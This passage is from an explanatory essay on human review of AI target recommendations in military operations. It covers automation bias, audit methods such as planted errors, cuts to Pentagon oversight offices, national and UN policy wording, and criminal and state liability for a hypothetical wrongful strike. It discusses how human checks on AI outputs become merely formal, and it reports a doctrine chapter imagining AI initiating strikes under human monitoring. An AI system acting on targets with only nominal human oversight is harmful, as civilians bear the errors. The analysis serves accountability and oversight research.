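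In an aviation experiment, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues (2000, *Automation Bias and Errors*) found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) but not errors of omission (overlooking what the system failed to flag).

### Designing the review

To help operators form their own view first, software could hide the label and score until they have recorded what the images show.

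Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this order outside the military, along with other ways of making people think before they rely on advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an army that lets users choose their favorite design may get the one that does least to prevent overreliance.

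Even when the score is hidden, the operator knows that the program flagged every target on the list, so the review isn't fully independent. Staff could mix in places the program didn't flag. Adding one for every four proposals would lengthen the list of 139 to about 174, which is substantial extra work for reviewers who are already short of time.

Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as the participants were. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. At the warehouse, the software could highlight three lorries that belong to a bakery, and the operator could feel reassured because the lorries are really there. A note that the system has no daytime images would be more useful because the operator would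 then know what to look for.

Showing the age and source of the data also helps operators judge a proposed target. The Cove's draft procedures would flag a proposal if the origin of the data is unknown, if an ally supplied it, or if developers have recently updated the model. The flag wouldn't stop a strike, but it would require more documentation and could trigger a later review. These suggestions are untested, but the case for showing dates is still strong because it takes little effort and the operator can't work out the age of an image from a score. A warning on every line would soon become easy to ignore, so the software could also withhold the score when the newest image is older than a set limit.

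The form an operator fills in can favour one answer. If a rejection needs a written reason and an approval takes one click, a tired operator has a small incentive to approve every time. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that incentive. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) gives some indirect support for this. People in the study made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The wording of the question also matters, because an operator can answer "Why do you approve?" with "high score" but can't answer "Which source outside the system supports this?" that way.

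The Cove suggests a second reviewer for strikes that have a high expected risk to civilians or that an ally recommended. Suppose the first operator approves 81 military objects and ten civilian ones. A second reviewer who also catches 80% of errors would cut the number of approved civilian objects to two. The second review would take another 30 hours at 20 minutes per case, and the reviewer might wrongly reject eight more military objects.

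A second reviewer can catch errors the first missed only if the two make different mistakes. In an aviation experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions. If both reviewers look at the same photograph, the second may miss everything the first missed. The second reviewer should therefore have different information and make their own decision before seeing the first.

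An army can also limit how many proposals an operator receives per hour. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for systems that stay within users' cognitive capacities. It also argues that an army that chose a faster method can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. A limit of three proposals an hour leaves 20 minutes for each, though an operator could still spend only 20 seconds on one.

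### Telling a real check from a formal one

Outsiders can rarely judge how well these reviews work. Tollast and colleagues note a lack of detailed public data on whether the checks in recent campaigns were sufficient, although armed forces could find out from their own records.

The rejection rate is the easiest figure to obtain, but it can be very misleading. Suppose two operators each reject 48 of the 139 proposals, a rejection rate of about 35%. The first rejects 39 civilian objects and nine military ones, a catch rate of 80%. The second picks 48 at random and on average rejects 17 civilian objects and 31 military ones, a catch rate of 35%. The first operator therefore approves ten civilian objects, while the second approves 32 on average.

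Average time per decision can mislead in a similar way. If an operator spends 20 seconds on each of 130 proposals and 20 minutes on each of the other nine, the average is about 96 seconds. An auditor who saw only the average might think that every proposal got about a minute and a half. The median, the middle value when the times are sorted, is 20 seconds. The auditor would learn still more from a log of which images and documents the operator opened.

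| Measure | Warning sign | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Far fewer rejections than the known number of false positives | Whether operators rejected the right proposals |
| Time per decision | Most approvals take less time than opening the images would | What the operator did with the time |
| Recorded reasons | The same sentence appears for many different buildings | Whether the operator thought of the reason before or after deciding |
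| Harm found after strikes | Investigators repeatedly find civilians where staff expected none | Which rejected proposals were real targets |
| Planted errors | Operators approve obvious mistakes | How they handle mistakes unlike the planted ones |

Recorded reasons are useful only if people mean the same thing by the same words. "Probable" might mean 55% to an operator and 90% to a commander. The 2022 American plan required the Joint Staff to standardise terms for levels of certainty, but the DoD Inspector General thought the Joint Staff's work might not achieve the plan's aim. In February 2026 the Inspector General issued separate, classified advice on standard targeting terms.

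Comparing approvals with the harm found afterwards tests the whole process, including what happened after the operator's decision. But if investigators look only at strikes that someone complains about, they will miss those whose survivors have fled or have no telephone. They should also examine a random sample of the strikes that drew no complaint.

### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to add proposals that supervisors know are wrong and count how many the operators reject. In airport security, software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

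The first requirement is that nobody can act on a planted proposal. The software has to remove it after the operator decides and before it reaches a commander, and a technical block should stop it from going further if the removal fails. If the block isn't completely reliable, supervisors should run the test only on a separate training system.

Suppose operators reject 80 of 100 planted errors. The measured catch rate is 80%, but another 100 errors might have produced 76 or 85 rejections. The standard error of the catch rate is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.04. A simple 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 72% to 88%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 71% to 87%.

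The usual list has 49 civilian objects, so operators who catch 87% of them would approve about six, and operators who catch 71% would approve about 14. Smaller tests measure the catch rate much less precisely. If operators reject eight of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so they could be very good or could be missing half the errors. If they reject 320 of 400, the interval narrows to between 76% and 84%.

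Supervisors need to include known real targets alongside the planted errors, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. Operators who catch the planted errors but reject only ten of 100 real targets are clearly telling the two groups apart, while those who reject 80 are rejecting most of what they see.

The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are. Suppose 50 of the 100 are easy, such as shadows labelled as lorries, and operators reject 48 of them. The other 50 are hard, showing real lorries at civilian buildings, and operators reject 32. In the earlier example of ten wrongly flagged warehouses, three were easy and seven were hard. With that mix, the expected catch rate is 0.3 × 96% plus 0.7 × 64%, or about 74%, compared with 80% in the test. The confidence interval doesn't account for this difference in difficulty, because it measures only chance variation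 among errors of the same kind.

Planted errors should also be rare. If a quarter of the list consists of tests, operators will expect them and pay more attention than usual. Adding five planted errors a day to a list of 139 targets would produce 100 tests in 20 days without changing the work much.

This method is less suited to testing outside checks, because an operator who telephones an aid organisation about an invented clinic will learn at once that it doesn't exist. Supervisors can test these checks in an exercise, with colleagues playing the aid organisation and the drone crew.

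### Testing before use and after each update

Before operators use the software in a war, testers should run it on cases that weren't in its training data, drawn from places similar to where the army will use it. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing software meant for another.

Testing also needs to include the operators. Testers could give one group of operators a set of cases with the software's proposals and another group the same cases without them. If the first group catches 70% of the civilian objects and the second catches 85%, the software is making people worse at spotting civilian objects, even if it passed every test when tested alone.

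Fast development leaves little time for testing. ASGARD, a British targeting system still at the prototype stage, went from contract in January 2025 to a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later, according to Human Rights Watch. It is much better to discover mistakes in an exercise than in a war, but testers still need time to establish what each object really was. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces in general are adopting AI faster than they can test it.

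Assaad and Dorsey want testing to continue throughout a system's life, including after software updates. Suppose the old version is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test cases, and the new version corrects 50 of those mistakes but makes 30 others. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 30 of the new version's 80 mistakes are ones operators haven't learned to look for. Staff should show operators these 30 before they use the new version, and repeat the planted-error test soon afterwards.

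Delaying an update that fixes a serious error can also lead to deaths. This is a good reason to keep a fixed set of test cases that a computer can run overnight. One of the Digital Targeting Web's principles is that legal, ethical and other safeguards "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards slow the process down because they add steps. They are right about a single targeting decision, but an automatic test can let staff release a safe update sooner than a manual test would.

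### Cuts to the offices that test weapons and track harm

The Pentagon has reduced the staff available for some of this work. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions. The office had 94 staff, including 82 civilians (Military Times, 2025), before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it on 27 May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that hindered speed and efficiency.

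The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 by January 2026, about half the original number. These totals are added up from figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The number of programs on the testing office's oversight list fell 35%, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, and GAO gives several causes for the drop.

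The totals don't show whether any targeting software left the list. GAO asks whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee classified programs and programs that use a faster purchasing route. AI targeting software could fall into either group.

The work on civilian harm has shrunk too. The 2022 plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Inspector General found that the department had made real progress by February 2025 but hadn't fully met any of the objectives by the end of September 2025. In February 2025 senior officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center. Hegseth hadn't announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped work. The Army halted funding for red-team instructors, and staff in several commands left or moved to other jobs.

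In a letter to Hegseth, Crow, Warren and other members of Congress cite press reports that about 90% of the civilian-harm mission is gone. The Pentagon's policy chief told the Inspector General that the centre still has full-time staff and therefore complies with the law. The Inspector General disagreed, saying that staffing alone was not enough because the law also gives the centre specific tasks.

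The most serious loss for auditing operators may be the data platform for recording civilian harm in a standard form. Developers had completed three of its five trial releases, and it was due to enter service on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. The Inspector General considers the platform necessary for three of the centre's nine legal purposes. Without standard records, staff can't easily compare what operators approved with what investigators later found.

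On 14 May 2026, the day the Inspector General's findings came out, the top American commander in the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). Evidence such as satellite images and survivors' accounts can still corroborate these reports, but someone has to collect it and match it to the record of each strike. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the Inspector General that the cuts increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their normal duties.

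## What states require and who answers for a wrong strike

None of the main government policies on military AI sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time for reviewing a proposal. They call for "appropriate" human judgement, care or oversight, and leave each armed force to decide what that means for an operator with 139 proposals to review. The best-known American policy covers only weapons, so it may not apply to the software that produced the list.

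### The American directive covers weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The American government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. The directive is concerned broadly with human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so it doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

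The directive covers only weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out and rank potential targets for an operator to choose from. A rocket launcher whose own computer ranks targets therefore falls under the directive. A separate program that ranks the same targets at headquarters probably doesn't, even if staff send every approved target straight to the launcher's crew. Maven is hard to place, because a user can go from a detected object to a strike order without leaving the program. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap, and thinks the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than start again.

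Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has mostly added reporting requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the act for 2026 requires notice of any waiver. None of these reports would show how long operators spend on proposals from a stand-alone program. The proposed AI Guardrails Act would write limits on the Pentagon's use of AI into statute, which only Congress could change, whereas the department can rewrite its own directive.

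The Pentagon may well be revising its 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in September, so it is worth checking whether a newer text has replaced the 2023 wording before relying on it.

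The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy, and NDTV carried their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a person initiates them. It also warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

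Both accounts can be true, since the official described the present and the chapter describes a possible future. At present, a strike doesn't happen if the operator does nothing. If software initiated strikes and a person only monitored them, doing nothing would let a strike go ahead, so a tired or overloaded operator would endanger civilians in a new way.

### British, NATO and international wording

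The Cove compares the American wording with British and NATO policy. The table adds the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 for other countries to endorse.

| Text | What it asks of people | Does it cover software that only proposes targets? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably only as part of a weapon system | Binds the Pentagon |
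| British Joint Service Publication 936 (November 2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Yes | Binds the defence ministry |
| NATO's principles for AI (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration (2023) | "appropriate care" | Yes | Political commitment |

Forty-two states asked for more in September 2025, when they called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Britain also uses this phrase in its wider AI policy, but says the control comes "through context-appropriate human involvement", which again relies on the flexible word "appropriate". These differences matter less than they may seem, because neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" comes with a test. If an operator clicks through a list at 20 seconds per proposal, one government could decide that this is "meaningful"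 control while another decides that it falls short of "appropriate" judgement.

NATO adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Under the Political Declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Human Rights Watch argues that the Declaration and similar documents describe "responsibility" so abstractly that they may obscure duties states already have. The training clause is more specific than this criticism suggests, but a state that ignores it faces no legal consequence.

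The wording causes a practical problem when allies share software. In The Cove's fictional 90-second strike, an ally built the system and compiled the evidence, and the Australian commander has to ask the legal adviser whose standard applies. The Cove says Australian commanders remain answerable to Australian law. It suggests that the adviser ask, among other things, whether evidence independent of the AI shows the target is lawful, and whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever standard the ally's tool reflects. An adviser with 30 seconds may not get through the list, but the first question alone would expose a proposal that rests entirely on the AI's score.

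### What the UN has agreed

The UN deals with military AI in general separately from autonomous weapons. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain. The resolution convened three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva and asked for a factual summary afterwards, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States were to discuss the Secretary-General's first report on the subject (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

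The UN resolution on military AI imposes no duty on anyone who reviews a target. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and five against, from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. UN members met to discuss military AI from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

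The talks on autonomous weapons are older and further advanced. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

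Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority of states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and describes how the draft changed on the last morning. At about two, it still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

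Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards the result as empty, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument is still possible. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a General Assembly committee vote. If those states give up on consensus in Geneva, they could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, probably without the main opponents.

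Even a strong treaty might not affect the operator's target list, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, and software that proposes targets to a person isn't one. States could still argue over whether a system counts as autonomous if its operators approve everything within seconds. Human Rights Watch wants governments to ensure that life-and-death decisions aren't "de facto automated", which would cover such a system, but it holds that decision support and autonomous weapons need separate rules.

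### Do the rules need to change?

One view is that existing law is enough if armed forces apply it. Under a draft at the November conference, the new instrument would have mainly "clarified" or "codified" existing law, adding rules only "where necessary". The duties to verify a target and take precautions don't depend on the tool, so an operator who skips a practicable check breaks them whether a program or a clerk proposed the target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) likewise notes that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Rules written for one technology can also go out of date, and a rule about machine learning might miss an old formula that produces equally bad lists.

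Outsiders can't tell whether an army is applying the law, because existing law doesn't require it to publish how many of its target proposals are wrong or how long operators spend on them. An argument that relies on the phrase "if applied" therefore assumes what is in dispute. The argument would be more convincing from a government that let an independent inspector test its operators.

Others want binding rules on decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch calls for these systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, for armed forces to be transparent about how they use AI, and for limits on speed and scale. It also wants states to spell out what existing duties require before deciding where new law is needed.

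Some of this could build on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which already requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The Cove reports a debate about whether decision-support software needs a fresh review when developers update, retrain or replace the underlying model. It would be much easier to check whether a state had repeated a review than whether it had kept "meaningful" control. Someone would still have to decide which updates are too small to need a review, or staff would be reviewing software every week.

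Opponents can object that publishing error rates would help the enemy. This objection is fairly weak, because an army could report the rates in secret to a parliamentary committee or an inspector. A more serious objection is that a treaty would bind only the states least likely to misuse the software, since Russia, the United States and Israel resisted a binding text even on autonomous weapons. Yet a treaty can influence states that never join it, as Additional Protocol I has influenced the United States and Israel, although that took decades.

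In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the British organisation Article 36, named after the duty to review weapons, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. The organisation argues that biased data can lead to attacks on the wrong people, that such systems encourage mass surveillance and label whole populations for the purpose of violence, and that they undermine law built around human decisions. Human Rights Watch also supports a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

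Some governments reply that AI could protect civilians. Article 36 answers that the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh harm people have suffered. Both sides could be right about the same war. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes without AI, and 10% hit the wrong target. With AI it carries out 3,000, and 5% hit the wrong target. The army has halved its error rate, but it has made 150 wrong strikes instead of 100. Deciding which matters more would require knowing what the 1,950 additional correct strikes achieved, and whether they shortened the war or only enlarged it.

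The scope of a halt also matters. Article 36 objects to AI as "a basis" for recommendations but also says that rules should prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. A ban on AI as any basis could include a program that draws boxes around lorries for an analyst to interpret, while a ban on AI as the primary basis might permit a ranked list as long as operators also took a brief look themselves. Neither ban would have to stop software that searches for clinics near a target, because that software doesn't recommend targets.

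Article 36 also says that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. This would be very hard to honour in wartime, since an enemy commander could claim the right as easily as a civilian. Still, the proposal identifies the use that has been justified least well, which is ranking people by phone records and other proxy features. The case for a halt is strongest for that use and weaker for software that finds tanks in open country, where an operator can usually see from the image whether the label is right.

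### Anthropic's conditions

Without agreed rules, a supplier may try to set limits by contract. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to drop its limits on using Claude for surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to The Cove, an executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February 2026. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request for an emergency stay. By the start of October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

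The company's condition on fully autonomous weapons would have done little to protect human review of a ranked target list. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Maven with Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February. If a person approved each of those targets, however briefly, the weapons weren't fully autonomous and this condition wouldn't have applied. A supplier that wanted to protect the human check would have to require something like a minimum review time or a tested rate at which reviewers catch errors.

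There is a reasonable case for letting suppliers set such terms, since a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails and can refuse to sell it for a use it thinks unsafe. Article 36 sees an opportunity for the private sector to show leadership here. The case against is that voters can't remove a company's directors, and an army can't plan around a supplier that might withdraw its software during a war. A supplier also rarely sees how a customer uses its product on a classified network, so it may not learn of a breach. And a refusal protects civilians only if the customer can't buy a similar model elsewhere without those terms.

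### A strike on a pump workshop

In a hypothetical case, a program labels a workshop "drone assembly site" with a score of 0.91. Six weeks earlier, a staff colonel had lowered the threshold for listing targets from 0.95 to 0.85 because the commander wanted more of them. At the old threshold, the workshop wouldn't have made the list. The developer's manual warns that the program is unreliable on small industrial buildings, but the army left the warning out of its training. An operator looks at the images for two minutes, sees crates and electric motors, and passes the proposal on. The commander approves it from a briefing. The strike kills eight people who were repairing irrigation pumps.

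The obvious criminal charge is attacking civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge, so the accused must have meant to carry out the attack and known that the people or objects under attack were civilian. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The operator meant to help attack something but believed it was a drone factory, so the operator lacked the required knowledge and is not guilty of this crime.

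A genuine mistake has this effect even if it is unreasonable. But judges may not believe that an unreasonable mistake was genuine, for example if an operator claims to have missed a sign saying "school". A lower standard may apply elsewhere. Additional Protocol I lists grave breaches committed "wilfully", and the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Galić* case in 2003 that this word includes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, but not mere negligence.

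Changing one fact at a time shows how this could affect the operator:

- The operator believes the system is nearly always right, because the instructors said so. This looks like an honest mistake, and the instructors' failings are a matter for the army.
- The operator knows that about a third of such proposals are wrong and approves this one without opening the images. A court that accepts recklessness could convict.
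- The operator recognises the pumps and passes the proposal on anyway. This is knowledge, and the high score is no defence.

The United States, Israel and Russia aren't members of the International Criminal Court, but it can still try their nationals in some circumstances, such as for crimes on a member's territory. In practice, a soldier's own country is much more likely to act. Military law can also punish carelessness that isn't a war crime. The American offence of dereliction of duty, for example, covers neglect. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, American commanders disciplined 16 people without criminal trials, and the military said the attack wasn't a war crime because it was unintentional.

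### The commander, the colonel and the company

The commander who approved the strike faces the same test of intent and knowledge as the operator. Under command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of failing to control subordinates. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I applies to superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was breaking the law, and who didn't take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and report them. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander who didn't know of the crimes can still be liable if they "should have known".

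This is a lower standard, but it applies only if someone else did wrong. Under the Rome Statute, the commander's subordinates must have committed a crime. If the operator made an innocent mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The software can't take the operator's place, because a program isn't a subordinate that can commit a crime. Article 86 uses the broader term "breach" and refers to disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility, so a commander who knew that operators routinely skipped practicable checks could face discipline even if none of them had committed a crime.

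The commander's position gets worse with time. Suppose a post-strike audit finds that 29 of every 110 approvals are wrong, as in the earlier example of operators who catch 40% of false positives. The commander reads the audit, changes nothing and approves ten more targets. Each is still about 74% likely to be lawful, but if the errors are independent, the commander can be about 95% sure (1 − 0.74¹⁰) that at least one of the ten is civilian.

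It is unclear whether the Rome Statute's test covers this, because a charge normally concerns a particular attack and the commander didn't know which one would be wrong. Recklessness fits much better, since the commander knew of the risk and could have reduced it. A prosecutor could also use Wolf's argument that attacks based on a very error-prone list may be indiscriminate. An audit therefore protects civilians by showing the army what to fix and by preventing anyone who reads it and carries on from claiming ignorance.

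The colonel who lowered the threshold affected the number of wrong proposals more than any single operator did. In the earlier example, a looser threshold added 74 proposals, of which 44 were civilian. This kind of decision is hard to prosecute because the colonel chose no target. To convict someone of assisting a war crime, a court generally needs a crime to have taken place, and Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires that the person who aided it acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The colonel wanted a longer list and perhaps did not consider what would be added.

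The colonel may still have broken the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, if that duty covers choices about thresholds, as Wolf argues. A colonel who tested the lower threshold, saw the 44 and hid the result from the operators would be in much more serious trouble than one who never tested it. This gives commanders a reason not to test. Armies can counter this by making the test compulsory, so that failing to run it is an offence under military rules.

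The developer warned the army that the program was unreliable on small industrial buildings. Its engineers almost certainly lack the intent required for a war crime, and the warning would also help the company against a civil claim. The US Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about but the government didn't. A company that had hidden test results on workshops would fail the last condition. Judges might also struggle to apply the requirement for precise specifications to a model that learned its rules from data. Human Rights Watch warns that the way suppliers design, license and contract out such systems makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

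### When nobody is guilty

Quite possibly, no court would convict anyone for the deaths at the workshop. The operator relied on training that left out a warning, the commander relied on the operator, the colonel met a demand for more targets, and the company gave its warning. Each person may have honestly believed the system was working, and some of those beliefs were reasonable. Criminal law judges each person's state of mind, so prosecutors can't prove intent by adding together several people's small failures.

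Legislators could close part of this gap by punishing negligence more severely. Operators might then be more careful, but they might also reject nearly every target or avoid writing down their doubts. The punishment would also tend to fall on the most junior person, who had two minutes to check the target and no manual, rather than on those who decided that was enough time.

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if nobody identifies a guilty individual. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Customary international law contains much the same rule. State responsibility depends on whether the state, acting through all the people involved, did what the law required.

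The army probably didn't do everything feasible to verify the target at the workshop. It lowered a threshold without measuring the effect, left a known weakness out of its training, and gave the operator two minutes when a drone or a telephone call might have revealed the pumps. If those checks were practicable, the army breached its duty to verify the target. The state would then have to stop the practice and make reparation, which could include compensation and an official apology. It couldn't pass this duty on to the developer. If an ally had supplied the list, the attacking state would still be responsible for its own attack, and the ally might also be responsible if it had knowingly helped with an unlawful one.

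Suppose instead that the army had measured its error rate and checked the workshop with an independent source, who wrongly but credibly reported drones inside. On the usual view of the law, a state that makes an honest and reasonable mistake after all feasible checks breaks no rule and owes no compensation. Some lawyers think the state has still attacked civilians and should have to pay. States often avoid this argument by paying without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

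The state must also investigate if there are grounds to suspect a war crime, and without an investigation nobody can tell whether a mistake was honest or reckless. The Cove proposes a record after every strike on an AI-recommended target, listing the model, its score, the evidence that people checked and any warning about the training data. In the workshop case, investigators would also need the threshold and the date the colonel changed it.

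The families of the eight dead may never see any of these records. Governments have traditionally brought Article 91 claims against each other, and foreign courts often can't hear a case against a state over its military operations. Human Rights Watch asks states to set up accessible ways for victims of military AI to obtain a remedy. Until states do so, the families' chances of receiving anything depend largely on whether the army investigates itself and chooses to pay.
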